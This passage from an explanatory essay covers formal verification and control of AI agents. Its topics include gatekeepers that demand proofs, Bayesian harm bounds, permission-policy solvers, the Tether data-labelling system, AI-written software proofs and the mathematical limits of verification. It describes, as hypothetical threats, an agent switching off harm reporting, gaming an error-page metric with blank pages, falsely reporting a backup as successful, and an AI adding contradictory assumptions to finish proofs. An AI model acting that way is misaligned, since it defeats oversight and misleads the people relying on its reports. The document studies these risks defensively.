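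Mathematicians call scores of this kind supermartingales, and the common proof language that Dalrymple's thesis proposes would support them along with other certificates. The company could let an AI system it doesn't trust search for such a score, because an independent checker could verify the result, as one does for Marabou's proofs.

Refusing an action can also be dangerous, because a server that nobody restarts may crash. The thesis therefore calls for a backup policy that performs less well but meets the specification in more situations. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which nobody can safely switch off in traffic. For the server agent, the backup might move customers to a spare machine and wake an engineer. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to the backup if they appear. A time limit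 can add protection by requiring the system to pass verification again or stop. Shorter periods are easier to verify, so a company that can prove little might still let its agent act alone for ten minutes.

A company could try to prove in advance that every action the agent might take is safe, but it would then have to reason about the agent's neural network, which is difficult. Using a gatekeeper to check actions one at a time doesn't require an explanation of the network, but the agent has to wait for a proof before each action.

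### Hardware that refuses to act without a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building this demand for proof into physical systems. Its "provable contracts" are secure hardware that checks for compliance with a formal specification before a device acts. A graphics processor would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and a drone would need such a proof to take off. Other contracts would govern how the contracts can be changed, for example by requiring a vote. The paper proposes starting with nuclear weapons, biohazard laboratories and the chips that run powerful AI.

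In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms, write programs that implement them, and prove that the programs meet a specification. People keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the final programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. This would avoid the problems of proving things about networks, but only if ordinary software can do the same work, which is far from clear for a job as open-ended as the server agent's.

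Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to guaranteed control, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. That reasoning holds as long as the proof's assumptions do, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row. A proof that assumes memory keeps what a program stores there does not cover such an attack. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware too, including its physical behaviour, and making it detect tampering. That would remove some assumptions, but the proof would then depend on a model of the chip.

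### A cautious estimate instead of a proof

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Going with the majority could mean rejecting the correct theory. Relying on whichever theory predicts the greatest danger would never underestimate the risk, but it might mean refusing almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take into account how plausible each theory is.

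The method gives each theory a weight, w, proportional to how plausible the theory was at the start multiplied by how well it predicts the data. Each theory also predicts a probability of harm, h. The method picks the theory with the largest product w × h and uses its h as the bound. The table shows how this might work for a restart.

| Theory | Weight | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
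| Nothing else uses the disk at night | 74% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| Payroll sometimes uses the disk at night | 25% | 10% | 0.025 |
| Restarts damage this disk | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is about 3.5%. The cautious method uses the payroll theory and gives a bound of 10%, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 5% would refuse.

The reason this works in the long run takes only a few lines. Let w* and h* be the weight and predicted harm of the true theory. The method chose the largest product, so w × h is at least w* × h*, and therefore

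h* ≤ h × (w / w*).

If the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, the true theory eventually has the greatest weight. Then w / w* is at most 1, and the true probability of harm is no higher than the bound.

Until then, the bound can be wrong. If restarts do damage the disk, the true risk in the table is 90%, not 10%. New evidence would correct this fairly quickly. Once the weight of the disk theory rose above about 3%, its product would be the largest and the bound would jump to 90%. But the theorem does not establish how much evidence is enough, and gathering that evidence might damage some disks. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that are not independent, which is closer to an agent's experience. Those bounds hold only with a chosen probability, and choosing a higher one makes them looser.

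The method also requires the true theory to start with some weight. If nobody thought of a theory that includes payroll, its weight is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. The remaining theory that best fits the data could still be wrong about harm.

One advantage of the method is that developers don't have to define harm formally. They do need a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They point out that an agent might interfere with that source so that harm goes unrecorded. For example, the server agent could switch off the program that reports lost data.

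### What a guarantee is worth if the model may be wrong

In the model for the restart example, a new batch of requests arrives with probability 1/3 at each step. If the true probability is 0.4, the risk of an outage is about 1.7%, 17 times the company's limit, even though the proof contains no mistake.

A short calculation shows how much such errors can matter. Let e be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if the world model is right, and let c be the probability that it is right. Harm can occur with a right model, which has a probability of at most c × e, or with a wrong one, which has a probability of at most 1 − c. Therefore

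P(harm) ≤ c × e + (1 − c) ≤ e + (1 − c).

If e is one in a billion and c is 99.9%, the bound is about one in a thousand. Improving the proof so that e is one in a trillion would barely change the bound. Raising c to 99.99% would lower it to about one in ten thousand.

This bound assumes that a wrong model always leads to harm. If harm followed in only 1% of such cases, the total risk would be about one in 100,000, but the company would need a reason to believe the 1% figure that didn't come from the model it is worried about. The company can do more by making the model cautious. If the restart model allowed for any arrival rate up to 0.4, it would not have to give the exact rate and would be right in more situations, but the gatekeeper would refuse more restarts, including the one it approved.

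Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for a system that acts over n steps. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proven specification holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this minimum is 99% for 10 steps and 37% for 1,000.

No proof can supply the value of c, so the company has to compare the model's predictions with what happens. The 3/n rule for clean trials applies again. If the model correctly predicts 3,000 independent and representative restarts, the company can be 95% confident that the model is wrong about at most 0.1% of restarts. The great advantage of testing the model rather than the agent is that the results depend on servers, which cannot detect a test and behave better during it.

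But the agent chooses which actions to propose. If the model is wrong about one command in a thousand, an agent trying to do damage needs to find only one such command. An agent with no bad aims might also find one by searching hard for plans that pass. The relevant value of c is therefore its value for the actions the agent proposes, which may be much lower than the average.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to the worry that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because breaking something often takes less knowledge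 than guaranteeing that it won't break, and people may not be able to read or check a model that an AI system uses internally.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine what to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition of harm. They give each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1 and choose a default value to represent what is normal in the situation. Under this definition, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

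Suppose a server is about to crash, which would lose an hour of customers' orders. The agent restarts it at once and loses five minutes of orders, but it could have lost none by first moving the customers to another server. If the default is that no orders are lost, the restart caused harm, because a better action was available. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of a specification that compares the agent's action with the agent doing nothing. By that standard the restart did no harm, because the customers would have lost more orders without it. Both definitions of harm are reasonable, and a gatekeeper's specification would need to state which one to use.

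Most harms are harder to formalise than lost orders. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the listener and the world that no specification could list. One alternative is to forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but this requires a way to find out what it believes. Another is to learn the specification from people's choices. However, most kinds of data are compatible with many sets of preferences, so even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the correct one.

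Engineers can also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of error pages that customers see. The substitute may track harm well until an AI system starts searching for ways to satisfy it. The server agent could eliminate error pages by sending customers blank pages instead. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to remain reliable when a capable system plans how to satisfy it.

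They recommend starting with systems whose specifications are simple, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, one can specify how far a car must stay from a pedestrian, even though nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a picture.

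Somebody also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. The server company might accept a 0.1% chance of an outage at each restart, while its employees might reject the same chance of missing their pay. Ammann treats this choice as an open problem for the social sciences as well as for mathematics, and asks how diverse groups could deliberate about risk and how to combine their preferences. The gatekeeper will also allow any harm that the specification leaves out. If the company's specification covers only the website and lost data, the gatekeeper would approve a plan that sends customers' records to an outside server for safekeeping.

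### The dispute over physical systems

In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argued that they would not produce strong guarantees against the major threats from AI any time soon. He pointed out that proofs are about symbols, and that engineers do not have complete symbolic descriptions of the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check its software for certain internal faults, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely. Software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, by one analysis that Dickson cites.

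Living things are much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to require a proof of safety. Dickson argued that predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating it inside a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, one of the simplest known. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of it as a starting point, and nobody has a way to collect them. Dickson suspected that even a guarantee with 50% confidence would require nearly as detailed a model as a guarantee with 100% confidence.

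Omohundro replied that he was proposing something much simpler. A synthesiser would refuse any sequence that lacked a digital signature from an approved authority, so it would not have to work out whether the sequence was dangerous. Its hardware would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would then cover the signature check and the tamper protection, which engineers can model far better than a virus. This is a strong answer on feasibility, but the proof would guarantee only that the synthesiser makes nothing unapproved. Whether the approved sequences are harmless would depend on the judgement of the people who approve them.

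Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden defects or secret entrances. He thought this would take continual physical inspection. Ammann lists a version of this problem as unsolved. Someone who did not carry out the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof describes the system they are using.

The two sides also disagreed about what ordinary engineering shows. Omohundro observed that engineers build bridges that stand for centuries, using equations and design rules that a computer could check. Another critic answered that those rules work because the designers want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro accepted that today's rules might not withstand a powerful adversary, and argued that this is why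 engineers need proofs that cover every possible attack. However, such a proof covers only the attacks that its model of the world includes.

An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof of safety might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate within certain limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. They concede that physics alone is not enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

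Dickson's objections are strongest for human bodies, minds and societies, and much weaker for machines built from known parts. The server agent is in between. Its surroundings are mostly software, which engineers can copy and examine exactly. But a harmless-looking command can trigger an unknown bug in a database on another machine. To rule that out, the world model would have to include that database's code, with the bug in it.

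### Self-driving cars and safety after the proof

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for self-driving cars, to show that proofs can be useful on real roads. The rules cover such things as following distance and right of way. A proof shows that a car will not cause a collision if it follows the rules, its sensors are accurate, and other road users behave within stated limits.

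In a simplified example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that takes half a second to react covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. If it slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 25 metres to stop, so it must stay at least 35 metres from a stationary obstacle. On ice it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 110 metres. A car that followed the 35-metre rule on ice would crash, even though the proof behind the rule is correct.

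Critics raised this kind of case when one supporter claimed that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. The supporter changed "have" to "cause" and added further conditions, such as that no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot avoid them. The corrected claim is defensible, but it is about blame more than injury. Courts and insurers may want that guarantee, but a parent choosing a street for a child to walk along would want one about injury.

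The supporter also suggested letting a neural network drive while simple, verified software blocks any action that breaks the rules. A critic doubted that this could work, because nobody could prove the software safe if it allowed enough for the car to drive well, and the car would hardly be able to drive if the software allowed only provably safe actions. The supporter replied that many of the rules amount to checks on speed and distance. Whether the approach works probably depends on the road, since driving very cautiously is a much bigger drawback for a taxi in a crowded city than for a shuttle on a private track.

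Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, thought the deeper problem was novelty. A self-driving car has to detect when its estimates are uncertain. Engineers can measure the ordinary noise in its sensors, but they cannot guarantee that it will detect a kind of object or behaviour that nobody anticipated. He concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is provable if the assumptions hold, and measuring progress by how far researchers reduce those assumptions. The supporter added the phrase to the title of his argument.

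Dietterich also argued that proving a system safe does not keep it safe. Drawing on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he described safety as something people have to maintain by watching for anomalies and near misses once the system is in use, finding the causes and changing the design. He said the biggest threat to this work is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the organisation responsible for it. In the bound e + (1 − c), the proof keeps e the same, but c falls as the world changes. If the server company adds a program and nobody updates the world model, the gatekeeper will keep approving restarts that are no longer safe.

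### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that gatekeepers could work in practice. The goal in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis was to demonstrate an AI system with quantitative guarantees that would be more robust than existing methods and outperform them in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. One group of projects would build tools for writing models and checking proofs. Another would train AI systems to build the models, find the proofs and control the equipment, and a third would apply the results.

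The demonstration also had a political aim. If it convinced experts that powerful AI could be restricted to systems with such guarantees and still be useful, governments and companies would have a reason to agree on that restriction. The thesis estimated that this would require a route that took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

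The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but thought he would probably reject every applicant. He also thought general-purpose models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA therefore cancelled the competition and decided to expand the tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

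Ammann's May 2026 thesis reports that the programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into the tools. It also says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. In 2024, the plan was for a gatekeeper to restrain a powerful AI system. In the new plan, AI agents mainly help people build verified software and hardware that can withstand attacks, including attacks by other AI systems. Controllers with certified monitors and backups, in fields such as energy and transport, remain a later goal.

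The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it has £59 million in funding. Several of its theory projects have closed, while others continue, including one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. Funding for cybersecurity work is open. In May 2026, Ammann said the programme still had to produce convincing demonstrations, and reported no completed gatekeeper controlling a real system.

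## Proving the software that limits what an AI agent can do

A gatekeeper that predicts what an action will do needs a model of the world. Checking only whether a rule permits the action is much easier. The company can leave the server agent's neural network unverified and prove which actions the ordinary software around it will let through. The proof holds even if the agent has a hidden objective.

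Security experts rate this work highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among possible projects, and formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a company that develops tools for overseeing agents.

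### Turning a permission policy into a formula

A permission policy is a written set of rules about which files, tools and networks an agent may use. Rules that look harmless individually may be unsafe in combination. Suppose the policy lets the server agent read customer records and send data to one internal machine, which stores reports, but doesn't let it send anything to the internet. A customer record might still reach the internet through that machine.

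To let a computer answer this, someone first translates the situation into statements that can be true or false:

- A: a record reaches the agent.
- M: a record reaches the internal machine.
- S: the internal machine can send data to the internet.
- N: a record reaches the internet.

A record can reach the internal machine only through the agent. It can reach the internet only through the internal machine, and only if that machine can send data there. In symbols, where ⇒ means "only if" and ∧ means "and",

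M ⇒ A

N ⇒ M ∧ S.

The company adds the outcome it fears, that N is true, and gives all four statements to a solver, which looks for values that make them all true at once. The solver immediately finds a case in which the record goes from the database to the agent, then to the internal machine, then to the internet. This is possible because the policy restricted the agent's connections but not the internal machine's.

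Suppose the company now blocks all outgoing connections from the internal machine, so S is false. N can be true only if S is true, so the solver reports that no values satisfy the conditions. This result covers all 16 combinations of true and false for the four statements.

Anyone could check 16 combinations by hand, but in a real policy the variables also stand for file paths, addresses and port numbers, and there may be infinitely many combinations. Solvers such as the widely used Z3 rule out whole groups of them by reasoning. *Policy Prover* documents a tool that runs Z3 on the policy of an agent's sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the agent runs). It gives examples of interactions that people find hard to keep track of, such as a wildcard that makes a short list of permitted connections much broader than it looks. Any solution the solver finds is a concrete example of the unwanted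 outcome, so an administrator can fix the policy before the agent makes use of the mistake.

The same method can compare two policies, which is useful when a company extends an agent's autonomy in small steps. The company uses the solver to search for an action that the new policy allows and the old one forbids. If there is none, the change grants nothing new. Otherwise, the company can check whether it meant to allow the action found.

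### What "no solution exists" depends on

The solver's answer about the formula is true of the company's servers only if the formula describes them correctly. If a technician later gives the internal machine an internet connection for software updates, S becomes true, but nobody could tell from the old result. The formula also has to include every route. None of its four statements describes a backup service, so the proof does not cover one that copies the reports elsewhere.

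The software that enforces the policy must also interpret each rule as the formula represents it, and both the translation and the solver, which is a large program, must be free of relevant bugs. If the solver runs out of time, the company has no answer and shouldn't treat that as a "no".

By September 2026, NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, included a prover for its policies. According to NVIDIA, the prover uses formal logic to verify what permissions a policy grants. A separate program, the supervisor, runs outside the agent's workload and checks the agent's outgoing requests against the policy. For some kinds of traffic, it can let the agent read through an interface but not write through it. It also keeps the real passwords and keys for outside services away from the agent, and inserts them into a request only after the request passes the checks.

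The proof in this design covers the policy and assumes that the supervisor works correctly. Because the prover checks rules instead of individual actions, it has to run only when the policy changes, and the agent doesn't have to wait for a proof before each command.

AI systems increasingly write the policies too. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a framework that uses Z3 to prove properties of rules in the Common Expression Language, which Google's policies can use. According to the announcement, an AI agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests too closely, passing them all but failing badly in production.

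### Tether and the history of a file

The formula for the customer records was simple because the agent could send nothing to the internet. If the agent also has to post status reports on an outside website, it has a permitted route to the internet, and the solver finds a solution. The software can safely allow both the records and the reports only if it tracks where the data in each file came from.

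*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, built mainly at Google DeepMind and Google. In the paper's example, an agent may read a sensitive inventory file and may upload a harmless report to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and then tries to upload that file again. The two upload commands are identical, so software that looks at each command separately has to allow both or refuse both. Tether labels each file and updates the labels as data moves.

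| Command | Report's label beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed, and the label becomes Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refused |

The labels are ordered, such as Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and the agent's working memory has one too. When the agent reads a file, its memory takes the higher of the two labels. When it writes from memory to a file, the file takes the higher of the two. If the agent copies the inventory through several temporary files, every copy has a label at least as high as the inventory's, so the company needs only one rule, however many files the data passes through.

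A second difficulty is that the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. One short command can start a script that opens many files and connections. Tether therefore first runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, holds back its network requests, and records the command's calls to the operating system. A component called Isolate translates these calls into a sequence of abstract actions of 11 kinds, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy permits the whole sequence, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

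As a precaution, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats data as having moved from the first to the second, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

### What Tether proves and what it only tests

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. They proved several facts about every policy in the language, including that adding a permissive rule cannot undo another rule's refusal, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves all the labels unchanged.

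Tether can also prove that a particular policy meets a requirement over any number of actions, such as that Secret data never enters the agent's memory. The memory starts with the lowest label, and only reading something or receiving data from the network can raise it. The policy refuses both if the data is Secret. The higher of two labels below Secret is itself below Secret, so if the memory's label is below Secret before an action, it is still below Secret afterwards. The proof therefore covers any number of actions, like the proof that a controller never leaves its safe region, but it is much easier because it concerns a handful of labels instead of a neural network.

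These proofs concern the abstract actions, so they depend on Isolate. If Isolate misses a copy, a sensitive file keeps the label Public and Tether may allow an upload that the policy forbids. Linux programs can move data in many ways, and nobody has proved that Isolate recognises all of them. Sistla and colleagues test it by generating random workflows whose correct labels they know, carrying out each step by a randomly chosen method, and comparing Isolate's labels with the correct ones. This is behavioural evidence, but it concerns a conventional program, which has no aims to hide from its testers. The trusted base also includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the disposable file layer, the network proxy and Lean itself.

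The researchers then ran Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, which together contain 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs. They used the same policy throughout and changed only the initial labels for each task. Among the runs whose actions Tether could fully trace, it blocked every attack. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. By the 3/n rule, even blocking all 344 attacks would only put an upper bound of about 0.9% on the miss rate for attacks like those in the benchmarks.

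At those false alarm rates, a company whose agent does 200 similar jobs a day would have 5 to 10 of them stopped needlessly. Running every command under a tracer also takes computing time. The prototype uses strace, a standard tracing tool, and Sistla and colleagues suggest a faster one for large-scale use.

The limit to traceable actions matters more for the server agent than for a coding agent. It excludes interactions such as database queries and exchanges with background programs, which make up much of a server administrator's work. Tether can detect and refuse these interactions, but then the agent could do little of its job. The company would probably have to combine Tether with controls inside the database.

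### AI makes software proofs much cheaper

Proving that more of Tether's components work correctly could reduce its trusted base, but until recently this would have taken far too much work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. Experts took years to produce a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

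In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

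The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test shows that a program did not crash on the inputs tried. The corresponding theorem is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, the places where a test starts running a library's code, and that the work took a few weeks.

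The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. No one will read proofs that long, so a program called Rocq checked them.

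Trying to prove a false theorem is also a good way to find out why it is false. According to OpenNET, Claude discovered hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the errors, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs make the program write past the end of its reserved memory. Attackers often exploit this type of bug.

In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python should behave. The proof doesn't show that the description is correct, so the researchers tested it by running 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 differences all came from known edge cases.

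A library can satisfy all 239 theorems and still return a wrong answer, as long as it doesn't crash. The theorems cover only code that the fuzz tests reach. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time, contains all its code in a single file, and runs with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the theorems do not automatically apply to the copies that the server company runs. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with proofs for the programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

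Other groups are closing some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the processor family used in most servers. Like Anthropic's proof, it applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved that the unmodified code behind the Signal messaging protocol has key security properties, such as authentication, which goes beyond proving the absence of crashes. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

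None of this work verifies an agent's permissions. But a network proxy or a component like Isolate is also conventional software, and proving it correct now looks realistic without many years of work by a team of specialists.

### Why a proof needs no trusted author

People can rely on an AI system for proofs that are meant to protect them from AI systems, because a proof, like the certificate for the restart, is much easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must either be an accepted axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. Checking a step requires no insight, so the checking program can be small enough for people to examine very carefully. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

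The same protection applies if the model is dishonest, unless the checker has a bug or the model can change the theorem or the axioms. People can guard against checker bugs by running a second, independently written checker. To protect the theorem, they have to control who can edit it.

Several projects divide the work this way. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 1,595 sessions in which agents worked on proofs about a compression library, while people kept authority over the specifications and the models. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives the AI somewhat more freedom by letting it invent intermediate statements about parts of the program, but the AI may not change what the finished library guarantees to its users. If an intermediate statement is too weak, the final proof fails, so the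 AI cannot use it to weaken those guarantees.

The checker is only one part of the trusted base. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common compression program. The fuzzing revealed that data could overflow its reserved memory in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is also part of Tether's trusted base. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", since people use the phrase for very different things.

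### Why people still have to read the specification

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. According to Tolmach and Klaus, people still have to judge whether the mathematical model matches the real program and whether the theorem expresses what they want. If one AI system writes the model, the theorem and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the theorem, errors in either can go unnoticed.

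When researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers, it returned essentially a textbook description of the general method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program. Proofs about compiled code largely avoid this problem because the theorem includes the program's actual instructions, so people have to check only the model of the processor and the operating system.

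An unsuitable theorem is harder to guard against. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers asked an AI system to write a formal version of the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The system's version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so this version of the false claim had a valid but useless proof.

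A theorem about permissions can be empty in the same way. Suppose someone proves that no customer record reaches the internet, assuming both that the agent reads records and that no program reads records. The theorem is true because its assumptions contradict each other. An AI system rewarded for every finished proof has an incentive to add assumptions like these.

A solver can catch this mistake. In the example with four statements, the company can drop the feared outcome and use the solver to check whether the remaining conditions have a solution. They do, because A and M can be true while S and N are false. The agent can therefore read a record and send it to the internal machine, as its job requires, so the theorem is about something that can happen. But no solver can detect that the company forgot to mention the backup service.

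Permission policies are at least short enough to read. The policy that Sistla and colleagues used for all their tests has about two dozen rules, compared with 26,000 trusted lines for Signal. An administrator who knows the company's systems could go through it in an afternoon, though finding what is missing would take longer.

### Harm that the rules allow

An agent can still do harm through actions the policy permits, even if the policy is perfect and perfectly enforced. The benchmarks for Tether include attacks that break no rule about how data moves, and Sistla and colleagues say no formal guardrail can stop these without making the agent less useful. For example, the server agent might write a report saying that last night's backup succeeded when it failed. The agent has permission to write reports, and every label is correct. To block the false report and allow true ones, the software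 would have to find out whether the backup worked.

The company can reduce such harm by permitting less, and software can limit an action without banning it entirely. Suppose the website has ten servers and needs six of them running. A rule could refuse any restart that would leave more than four servers down at once. If d servers are down, the rule allows another restart only when d + 1 is at most 4, so no sequence of restarts by the agent can take d above 4. If no server fails for another reason, at least six keep running, even if the agent is trying to bring down the website. Proving this takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

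The rule still permits the restart that ruins the payroll records, because it counts servers and not the programs running on them. The company could add payroll to the rule, then other programs as people remember them. Each addition extends the proof to one more kind of accident, if someone thinks of it beforehand and the software can detect it. Formulas about files, servers and networks also leave out the employees who read the agent's reports and act on them.

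## Limits set by mathematics

Better tools and faster computers will let people prove more about AI systems, but they cannot remove limits that come from mathematics. How much such a limit matters depends on exactly what the theorem behind it rules out, and on whether a company checking a single agent needs what it rules out. Critics of verification sometimes overlook this and cite a limit as if it settled the matter.

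### No procedure can judge every program

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, covers properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever delete a database, and not properties of their text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof builds on an older result about whether programs stop. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Then H could be used to write a program T that takes the text of any program and determines whether that program would stop when given its own text. T then does the opposite, running forever if the program would stop and stopping if it would not. Given its own text, T would stop if and only if it did not stop. That is impossible, so H cannot exist.

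Suppose a program D could always tell whether a program ever deletes the database. To find out whether a program P stops, one could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database if and only if P stops, so D could be used to decide whether P stops, as H was supposed to do. D therefore cannot exist either, and much the same argument works for any other property of what programs do.

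Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program and always gives a right answer. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. A gatekeeper that rejects every program it cannot prove safe is a checker of this kind. The theorem implies that it will reject some safe programs, which matters to the company only if it needs one of them.

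The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can easily confirm that a program contains no instruction that can write to the database, and any program that passes won't write to it. Omohundro answers critics who raise the halting problem by saying that engineers can design their software to be provable, which relies on conditions like this one. People can often prove things about a particular program even if it wasn't designed that way, as Anthropic showed with its proofs about existing open-source libraries.

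The company can also stop a program without working out what it will do. A filter on delete commands that has been proved correct works for any program with no other route to the database, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a single pass through a neural network, because the pass takes a fixed number of operations and always finishes. An agent that runs in a loop and keeps notes could in theory carry out any computation, but only with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. In principle, one could follow it until then, but a single kilobyte of memory already has about 10^2466 possible states, so the practical obstacle for real systems is the amount of computation required.

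### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "7" have low complexity, and a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan combines an AI system's input, its output and the policy into one text x, and proves that for any sound proof system there is a threshold above which no statement of this form has a proof:

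x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n.

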